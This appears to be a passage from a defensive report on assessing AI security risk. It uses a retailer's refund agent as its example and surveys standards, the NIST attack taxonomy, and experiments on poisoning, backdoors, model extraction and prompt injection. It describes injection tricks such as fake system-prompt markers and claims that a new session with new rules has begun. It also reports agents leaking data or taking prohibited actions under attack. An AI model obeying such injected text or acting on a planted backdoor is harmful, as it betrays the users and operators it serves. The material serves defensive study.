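Official guidance took both approaches from the beginning. In October 2023, CISA (2023) and its partners updated their general advice to software manufacturers and extended it to manufacturers of AI systems. On 26 November, CISA (2023) and the NCSC announced the separate guidelines for AI, which 23 cybersecurity organisations backed.

The NCSC presented its separate AI guidelines as an extension of existing practice, and aligned them closely with its own advice on secure development and with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The guidelines call for organisations to consider new vulnerabilities "alongside standard cyber security threats" and to hold AI suppliers to the standards they set for other software. The main reply to the charge of duplication is that a team keeps its existing controls and adds questions those controls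 don't cover, such as what an assistant might do after reading a letter that contains malicious instructions.

The UK government based a draft code on the guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, and took comments from May to August 2024. It received 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know, according to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Among the opponents who gave reasons, a frequent objection was that a new standard was unnecessary. Others wanted mandatory requirements immediately.

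These figures show that the plan was popular among those who replied, but not whether AI needs separate methods. The question covered a voluntary code and a global standard together, and respondents chose to take part. A trade association could also speak for many companies in one response. The government responded to concerns about the number of codes by promising a consistent message to industry, and it commissioned a guide to implementing the new code. It also revised the principles that repeated software requirements to tie them more closely to AI risks.

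The government published the finished Code on 31 January 2025 and told readers to treat it as an "addendum" to its code for software. This meets techUK's objection in principle, because an addendum adds to existing requirements without replacing them. Using two documents still takes work, though, and the government says a software company that also offers AI services probably falls under both.

ETSI published its technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) said it appeared indistinguishable from the UK Code, with the same thirteen principles and five phases, and noted that ETSI hadn't mentioned the British role. ETSI then told the magazine that the UK's technology department and the NCSC had written the precursor guidance. The guidelines, the Code and the specification agree largely because each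 grew out of the one before, so they aren't three independent confirmations that AI needs separate treatment.

The specification became a full European Standard in December 2025, after a vote by national standards organisations. ETSI (2026) announced it as a response to a "distinct cybersecurity challenge", and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* likewise described AI as a distinct category of technology for security purposes. The standard itself is less radical than that description, since it defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and organisations are expected to assess outside AI components in line with their existing software processes.

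By January 2026, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, techUK was offering to help the government promote cybersecurity principles. It welcomed the standard as progress towards the common international rules it had wanted in 2024, but didn't withdraw its earlier complaint about overlapping codes.

NIST's overlays come closer to what techUK's members had asked for, because they adapt an existing catalogue of controls to AI. Once NIST finishes them, an insurer that already uses the catalogue can add the AI material to its existing list. An insurer that follows the European Standard gets a single document about AI, with references to related standards, but has to work out which requirements its controls already meet.

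## Listing what needs protecting and who might attack it

A risk assessment starts with an inventory and a threat model. The inventory lists the assets, the people responsible for them and the ways outsiders can reach them. The threat model describes who might attack and what they want, know and can do. Most organisations already list their computers and software, but those lists rarely include prompts, training data or the permissions of an AI agent.

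### A retailer's refund assistant

Suppose an online retailer runs an AI agent for its customer service team. The agent reads the team's email, looks up orders and issues refunds, and staff can also type requests to it. The retailer rents the language model from a supplier through an API. It also uses a damage checker, a small image model that its data team trained on photos from past complaints. Every month the data team retrains the checker on new photos, which staff labelled when they decided each case.

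The retailer can draw up the inventory by tracing one email through the system, because each step uses something that an attacker could steal, alter or block. A customer writes that a vase arrived broken and attaches a photo. Software places the email in the prompt after the system prompt, which contains the refund rules. The model requests the order record, and the order database returns it. The damage checker labels the photo "damaged". The model looks up the returns policy on the retailer's help pages, requests a refund and writes a reply. Ordinary software passes the refund to the payment system and sends the reply.

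| Asset | Who is responsible | What an attack could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, photos and order records | Customer service, as data custodian | Strangers read customers' addresses and purchases |
| System prompt and refund rules | Customer service | Fraudsters learn the rules, or someone changes them |
| Refund tool and its payment password | Finance | The retailer loses money |
| Language model | The supplier, as developer | A tampered model misbehaves for every customer of the supplier |
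| Damage checker and its training photos | The retailer's data team | Fraudsters copy the checker or corrupt what it learns |
| Help pages | Web team | The assistant applies a false policy |
| Logs of prompts and tool requests | IT security | Customer data leaks, or investigators lose their evidence |
| The email service as a whole | Customer service | Complaints go unanswered |

The retailer also needs a list of the points where untrusted text enters the prompt. These include the email, with its attachments and any words visible in a photo, couriers' tracking notes, and product descriptions written by independent sellers on the retailer's website. The order record also contains untrusted text, since the customer typed the delivery instructions, but a programmer may overlook this because the record comes from the retailer's own database. Whether to trust a piece of text depends on who can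 write it, regardless of where the retailer stores it.

The model's output belongs on the list too. Hamin and colleagues, in the 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, note that an application may use a model's output to fill part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. If the model reads a stranger's email, text in that email can then affect programs that never read it themselves.

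### How NIST classifies attacks

The 2025 edition gives security teams common terms for describing a threat. It separates predictive AI, such as the damage checker, from generative AI, such as the language model, and classifies each attack by four features.

One is the stage of the system's life. Attacks happen either during training or during deployment, when the model is in use.

Threats can also be classified by the attacker's goal. Hamin and colleagues list loss of availability, integrity and privacy. They use "privacy" roughly as other security specialists use "confidentiality", so it covers secrets about the model as well as people's data. For generative AI they add misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

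Capabilities are what the attacker can control or reach. For generative AI there are four: control of some training data, control of the model itself, the ability to send it queries, and control of resources that it reads while running, such as documents and web pages. Capabilities are the most useful part of the classification to the retailer because they connect to the list of entry points. For example, anyone with an email address can control a resource that the assistant reads by sending an email.

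The last feature is the attacker's knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system as other users do. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but researchers study them to find out how well a system would withstand the worst case.

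| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Route into the retailer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Photos that the checker will later learn from |
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of the input | The photo attached to a complaint |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Queries | The checker's answers |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Many queries | The checker's answers |
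| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Access as a user | Requests that staff type |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Control of material the model reads | Emails, delivery instructions, product descriptions |

Every attack in the catalogue has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. The retailer can put these identifiers in its risk register so that the security team and the supplier know they are discussing the same attack.

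The catalogue covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves break-ins to ordinary security guidance. By design, it also does not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about the attacks it lists.

The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly and describes security research on them as being at an early stage. The draft that NIST published on 9 November 2026 focuses on attacks on agents and measures against them, according to its announcement, and adds an index of these attacks (NIST, 2026). It keeps the classification by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, so the index may still change. For now, the retailer could take its terms from the 2025 edition and use the draft to check whether it has missed any attacks on agents.

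### Poisoning

If an attacker supplies some of a model's training examples, training adjusts the weights to fit them along with the rest. The attacker may want to make the model unreliable in general, to change its answer for a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor links a trigger, such as a small mark in a photo, to the answer the attacker wants.

The retailer's customers choose which photos to send, but staff label them. Hamin and colleagues call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label". It typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker also sets the labels, but it's more realistic. Suppose a fraud group sends many photos of broken items, all with the same mark in the corner. Staff correctly label them "damaged". The checker may learn to associate the mark with damage, and the group can then add it to photos of intact goods.

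General poisoning usually shows up as a drop in accuracy, but a backdoored model can still pass an accuracy test because the test photos don't contain the trigger.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, which is called model poisoning. This is mainly a concern when a model comes from someone else. A false help page, which people sometimes also call poisoning, changes what the assistant reads but not the weights, so the retailer can correct the page without retraining the model. The 2025 edition lists this attack under indirect prompt injection.

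### Evasion

Suppose a fraudster photographs an intact vase and alters the photo so that the checker answers "damaged". Researchers commonly write the attacker's problem like this:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*, *w*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

- *x* is the original photo, as a list of pixel values.
- *δ* (delta) is the change to the photo, with one number for each pixel.
- *w* is the checker's weights, which the attacker can't alter.
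- *f*(*x* + *δ*, *w*) is the checker's output for the altered photo.
- *y* is the correct label, here "undamaged".
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.02, the loss rises from about 0.05 to 3.9.
- ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. It may be the largest change to any pixel, the number of changed pixels, or a combined distance over all of them.
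- *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. If it is small enough, a person sees no difference.

An evasion attack changes the input *x* to raise the model's loss while keeping the weights *w* fixed, whereas training changes *w* to lower the loss on fixed examples. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the loss.

A simplified model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the checker computed its score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a million pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and an *ε* of 0.01, the score rises by 10, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Real image models are more complicated, but they often behave similarly over small changes.

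Attackers who don't know a model's weights can query it, altering its inputs and observing how its answers change. According to Hamin and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find an altered input that fools it and try the same input on the real target, because different models often make the same mistakes. Some inputs limit what attackers can change, since an altered malware file still has to run and altered text has to keep its meaning.

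Researchers assume the limit *ε*, but a criminal doesn't have to respect it. The 2025 edition describes a case in which attackers got past a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, without solving any optimisation problem. The retailer should therefore plan for crude edits and entirely fake photos as well as invisible changes.

### Membership inference and model extraction

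Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because training lowers the loss on training examples, so a model often fits them better than similar examples it hasn't seen. In one widely used method, the attacker calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. Attackers who see only the model's predicted labels can use other methods.

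The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals. For the damage checker, it reveals that a customer once complained about a broken item, which is not very sensitive, but for a model trained on patients with a rare disease, it reveals a diagnosis. Attackers can also test for membership when extracting training data, to tell real records from invented ones in the model's outputs.

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. An attacker sends many inputs, records the answers, and either trains a copy on them or treats them as equations and solves for the weights. Hamin and colleagues report theoretical results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. Those results don't rule out partial extraction. Hamin and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Carlini and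 colleagues used ordinary queries to recover one layer of commercial language models, up to symmetries.

A copy of the damage checker would be worth little on the market, but a fraud group could use it to test altered photos privately and send the retailer only those that pass. Extraction therefore belongs in the threat model.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the model by typing text that overrides the developer's or operator's instructions. A jailbreak is a direct attack that bypasses restrictions on what the model will produce. Other direct attacks extract the system prompt or misuse the model's tools.

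In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never uses the system, and the user is often the victim. For example, if a retailer's customer service team uses an AI assistant to read email, an instruction that a customer hides in an email is an indirect injection. If the customer typed that instruction into a chat service on the retailer's website that ran the same model, it would be a direct injection. The threat model should therefore record how an attack reaches the model as well as the attack's name.

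Indirect injection can serve several goals:

- **Availability:** hidden text sends the assistant off on a very long task, and other emails wait.
- **Integrity:** a seller's product description makes the assistant refuse valid refunds for that product.
- **Privacy:** an email makes the assistant include another customer's address in its reply.

An assistant that both reads and sends email also creates a risk of self-spreading attacks. Hamin and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. If a recipient's assistant reads the email, the attack could spread further.

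### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public knowledge base of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups these methods by what the attacker is trying to do at each step, such as gathering information, gaining access or taking data out. Its layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base on ordinary computer attacks, which many security teams already use.

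The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes short lists of common weaknesses. Its 2025 list for applications built on large language models has ten entries, beginning with prompt injection. Another entry, "excessive agency", means that a model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. OWASP also has a list for agents.

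The OWASP lists are most useful while the retailer is designing the assistant. A programmer can go through ten entries in an afternoon and ask, for example, whether the assistant needs to change delivery addresses at all. ATLAS is more useful once there is a design to attack. The security team can write out a possible attack step by step. A fraud group might learn that an AI agent answers the retailer's email, send harmless messages to study the replies, then send an email with hidden instructions and collect the refund. For each step, the team can ask what it would see in the logs.

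Neither source ranks the retailer's own risks. OWASP's contributors don't know how much money the assistant can pay out. Readers of ATLAS also have to separate incidents from demonstrations. Hamin and colleagues cite ATLAS for a real poisoning incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspected malware. They also cite it for ways to evade commercial security products that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal is known to have used.

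### Classes of attacker

RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, a study of how attackers might steal the weights of advanced models. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to their resources and abilities:

- **OC1:** amateurs
- **OC2:** professionals who attack when they see an opportunity
- **OC3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
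- **OC4:** standard operations by leading state-level cyber organisations
- **OC5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that this puts money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access on a single scale. Insiders fit the scale badly, because a refund clerk may know nothing about hacking and still have a valid login.

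The study identifies 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. Only five are specific to AI, including model extraction. The others include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and burglary. RAND used expert opinion to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each one is for each class of attacker against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that decides not to defend against states can leave out some expensive protections.

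These scores are judgements, and their reliability varies. Experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, and most considered the AI-specific methods highly uncertain. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since many state operations never become public.

The scores don't carry over to the retailer. The study leaves out training data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are unlikely to help anyone steal weights, and the retailer doesn't hold the language model's weights anyway. A state that wanted them would attack the supplier. The classes themselves are still useful for filling in a threat model:

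| Attacker | Aim | Route | Knowledge | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | A refund for an intact item | Emails and photos | The replies | OC1 |
| Fraud group | Many refunds, or customers' addresses | Emails from many accounts; photos for the checker to learn from | Replies to many trial requests | OC2 or OC3 |
| Seller on the website | Fewer refunds on its own goods | Product descriptions | The effect on its refunds | OC1 or OC2 |
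| Customer service employee | Refunds for a friend | Requests typed to the assistant | The refund rules and daily routine | OC3 |

An entry is specific enough when someone else could design a test from it. For example, someone could design a test from "A seller hides instructions in a product description, and the assistant refuses a valid refund," but not from "prompt injection" alone.

RAND has since applied the same five classes to a different asset. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run, and identify 44 ways to obtain this knowledge. Unlike weights, it's spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Participants in the study rated threats from human intelligence (spying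 through people) as highly feasible for all five classes. This mainly concerns the supplier, but the retailer has a small version of the same problem, because every clerk knows the refund rules and protecting the file that contains them doesn't stop a clerk from describing them to a friend.

### What inventories leave out

Some models are left off the list. A manager might connect the complaints inbox to an online service that summarises text, or the maker of the retailer's help desk software might add an AI feature in an update. The data team may have left last year's damage checker on a test server, along with its training photos. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers get around a company's main defences. The retailer can look for missing models in purchase records, software release notes and the list of outside services that its network contacts. An annual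 survey of staff would miss the help desk feature, because nobody decided to install it.

Another mistake is to list the supplier's model as a trusted component because the supplier is reputable. Hamin and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. They also cite research in which a model appeared harmless until someone quantised it, storing its weights with less precision so that it could run on cheaper hardware. The version the supplier tested may therefore differ from the version in use. Hamin and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application to limit the harm from any output an attacker controls. The retailer's inventory should at least record the supplier, the exact version and who is told when it changes.

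The most damaging thing to leave out of an agent's inventory entry is its permissions. An entry that reads "email assistant, rented model" could describe a system that only drafts replies for staff to check. The retailer's assistant opens orders and pays out money, so its entry has to list each tool, the account it uses and everything that account can do. Suppose a programmer reused a finance team account that can open any order and send refunds to any card. The system prompt may instruct the model to refund only the sender's own orders to the original card, but this doesn't restrict the account, so the entry should still read "can refund any order to any card".

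## What experiments show about which attacks work

A threat model describes attacks that could happen, but to rank them the retailer also needs to know which ones work. Researchers who have tried several of these attacks on real models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim in a given test. The rate depends heavily on the test. Attacks on one commercial model of early 2026 succeeded 0% of the time in one setting and 78.6% in another.

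The best evidence concerns prompt injection, because many people have attacked commercial models in public contests. Experiments on data poisoning and model extraction have produced narrower results.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker can try to plant a backdoor in a language model by putting poisoned pages on the public web. Researchers used to express the number of pages needed as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed in 2024 that controlling 0.1% of the data is enough. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

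In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, received either half or twice as many. The largest models were therefore trained on far more text than the smallest. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each model's training data.

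Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase, and 400 to 900 random tokens, in that order. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token. At a perplexity of 200, each token is about as hard to predict as a draw from 200 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

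With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the total:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text at 20 tokens per weight | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
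| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents that would make up 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, adding data gives the developer more text to check without making the attacker's work harder. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger datasets also offer more places to plant documents. Their measurements directly support only the weaker claim that poisoning didn't become harder between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Many commercial models are far larger, and extending the result to them is a reasonable guess.

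Two further experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. In one, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the public API.

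Fine-tuning is also the case closest to the retailer's. If the retailer fine-tuned its language model on 100,000 old emails and their replies, it couldn't rely on the genuine emails to dilute the malicious ones. However, the attacker in the experiment wrote both the request and the answer, whereas the retailer's staff write the answers. The damage checker is an image model, so the figure of 250 doesn't show how many photos would corrupt it. It would still be sensible to ask how many training photos one group of customers could supply, as well as what percentage.

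The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was very narrow. It is a nuisance but doesn't let an attacker steal anything. The team chose it because they could measure it during the first phase of training, without fine-tuning the model for a task. They didn't test whether a similar number of documents could make an agent send out customer files in particular circumstances, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples.

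They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful and harmless assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training, but they tested models of only up to 7 billion weights, and the larger ones had been trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but they hadn't planted theirs during the first phase of training.

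Getting the documents into the training data is probably the easier part. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is far more than 250 documents. A developer's filters might remove some of the poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues placed theirs directly in the training data, so their results don't show how many would get past such filters.

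### A contest against 22 AI agents

In spring 2025, Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents that ran on 22 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one, participants tried to make a shopping agent buy a gun, even though it had information that its user was 14. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw immediately whether an attack had worked. An AI judge scored the attempts, and human experts decided appeals. The prize pool was $171,800.

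Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. Zou and colleagues instead divide successes by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts, and get 12.7%. They also report 100%, because participants eventually made every model break the rules in every way they were asked to try. For the retailer, 3.4% is the closest of these figures to the chance that one hostile email works, and 100% is the closest to what a patient group of attackers can achieve.

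Indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones:

| What the attack achieved | Direct, % of sessions | Indirect, % of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All attacks | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Participants chose which route to take and the scenarios differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But the gap appears in every category that includes both kinds of attack, and it is widest for prohibited actions, which would include an improper refund. Instructions hidden in an email therefore deserve more of the retailer's attention than instructions typed by a clerk.

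Some of the most common methods were simple. Participants enclosed false instructions in markers like those that open a system prompt, imitated the model's reasoning to argue that the action was allowed, or announced that a new session had begun with new rules. All three methods exploit the single channel for instructions and data that David C described.

Attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others, especially when participants had developed them against a resistant model. One template, in which the attacker only had to swap in a new harmful task, succeeded for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and for 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A fraud group can therefore practise on any model it can rent, so the retailer gains little from keeping its choice of model secret. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o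 and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attack didn't improve in proportion.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. A single query broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and after ten queries most models were close to 100%. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the researchers had already discarded the failed attacks. They are a fair estimate for an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, but too high for a dishonest customer who invents their own.

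### Rates in late 2026

Newer models resist such attacks much better. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model.) Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 indirect attacks in 37 scenarios. People had written the attacks for its public contests, and Gray Swan picked those that worked on many models. The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of tries:

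| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 tries also varied with the task, from 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen to 0.3% for programming and 0.0% when it called tools. The retailer's assistant calls tools, so 0.0% is the closest figure, but none of the 37 scenarios is the retailer's own system, so it would be a mistake to write 0% in the risk register.

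OpenAI published a card for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against the model. In OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-5.6, attacks also succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The gap between direct and indirect attacks seen in the 2025 contest therefore persists, although both rates are now much lower. The 2.87% rate is not evidence that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Fable 5.1, because the two companies report different tests.

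PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI security services, says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model had resisted every other published set of attacks until new ones were written for longer and more realistic work. This is a reason to treat very low attack success rates on established tests with some caution.

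### Recovering one layer of a model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). This is the best-known extraction experiment on commercial language models, and Hamin and colleagues cite it.

The attack relies on some linear algebra. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

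*z* = *Wh*

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row per token and *d* columns, and *z* is the resulting list of scores. Every *z* is therefore a combination of the same *d* columns, and *d* is much smaller than the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary.

The attacker sends many different prompts and works out the scores for each. Each new list of scores adds something that the attacker couldn't have made by scaling and adding the earlier lists, until there are *d* independent lists. The attacker learns *d* by counting them. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

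The collected lists also span the same space as the columns of *W*, so the attacker can use them to calculate *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *d*-by-*d* table that mixes the columns. This is what recovering the layer "up to symmetries" means. The mixing does not harm the copy, because *WG* applied to *G*⁻¹*h* gives exactly the same scores as *W* applied to *h*.

Carlini and colleagues also found the value of *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The experiment showed for the first time that ordinary API answers can leak exact weights. But an attacker who has only the last layer is still far from a working copy, because the earlier layers do most of the processing. The same method can't recover those layers because they aren't a single multiplication.

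Theoretical work has followed. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists what researchers had taken from language models by then: the last layer, some prompts, and the rule for picking each token. Its own contribution concerns a simpler class of models that includes hidden Markov models, which generate words from a hidden state that changes at random. Such results help establish what is possible in principle, but they don't give the retailer an estimate for a commercial model or for its own damage checker.

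An attacker who doesn't need the exact weights can train a copy on the model's answers. Developers also do this with their own models and call it *distillation*. It would be slow against the damage checker because outsiders can't query it directly. For each query, the fraud group has to place an order and file a complaint, and it learns only whether the refund arrives.

### How to read an attack success rate

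Published rates are hard to compare, partly because testers use different attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of attacks that people wrote for other models in contests. Anthropic leaves any model targeted in those contests out of the comparison, since attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 measures resistance to attackers who haven't studied it. Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapted to those defences.

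The choice of attacks can change a rate even when the model stays the same. At Opus 5's release, it scored 2.0% after 15 tries on this benchmark and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In the September card, the two models scored 4.8% and 6.5%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing its models with a filter that passes some requests to an older model. Anthropic found that the filter didn't make attacks more successful, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the increase.

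The number of tries matters as much, since an attacker who fails can send another email. VentureBeat compared the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through the screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Some published attack success rates count each attempt separately, even when the attacker gets many attempts. In its tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The percentage of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be considerably higher.

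Results also depend on whether the test covers the model alone or a whole system. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1%. The test of Fable 5.1 fell between these two cases. Gray Swan ran it without protections specific to prompt injection but with the filter in place, and an older model, Opus 4.8, handled 23% of the runs. Other companies' models were tested through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included.

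None of these tests covers the retailer's own software. An injection that succeeds against the model may gain the attacker nothing if the payment system rejects refunds to unknown cards, but one success may be very expensive if the assistant uses the finance team's account. The published rate measures how often an attack influences the model, and the retailer has to work out the consequences from its own inventory of systems.

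A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successes about one time in twenty (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 2%, even if the scenarios are typical and the attacks are as good as a criminal's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in a different kind of test, of whether the model behaves as intended, doesn't establish reliability across settings.

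Finally, the retailer should check whether it uses the model that was tested. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), less than ten weeks after the card with the 1.0% figure. Newer models have mostly been more resistant, but a retailer can't assume that of every update, and it may be running an older or cheaper model than the one tested. A useful entry in the risk register would give the rate, the exact model version, the date, the source of the attacks, the number of tries and the safeguards in place. An entry might read, "Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026, attacks from public contests, 15 tries, no injection-specific safeguards: 1.0%; not tested on our refund tool."

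## What real incidents show about how often attacks happen

An attack success rate measures the share of attempted attacks that succeed. To estimate its losses, the retailer also needs to know how often people attempt attacks, which contests and benchmarks don't measure. Real incidents provide some evidence of this, though less than their publicity suggests. The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 are a flaw in a Microsoft product, a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange and a dispute about copied models.

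### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material just by sending an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Its number is CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of software flaws.

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection that ends in a data leak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

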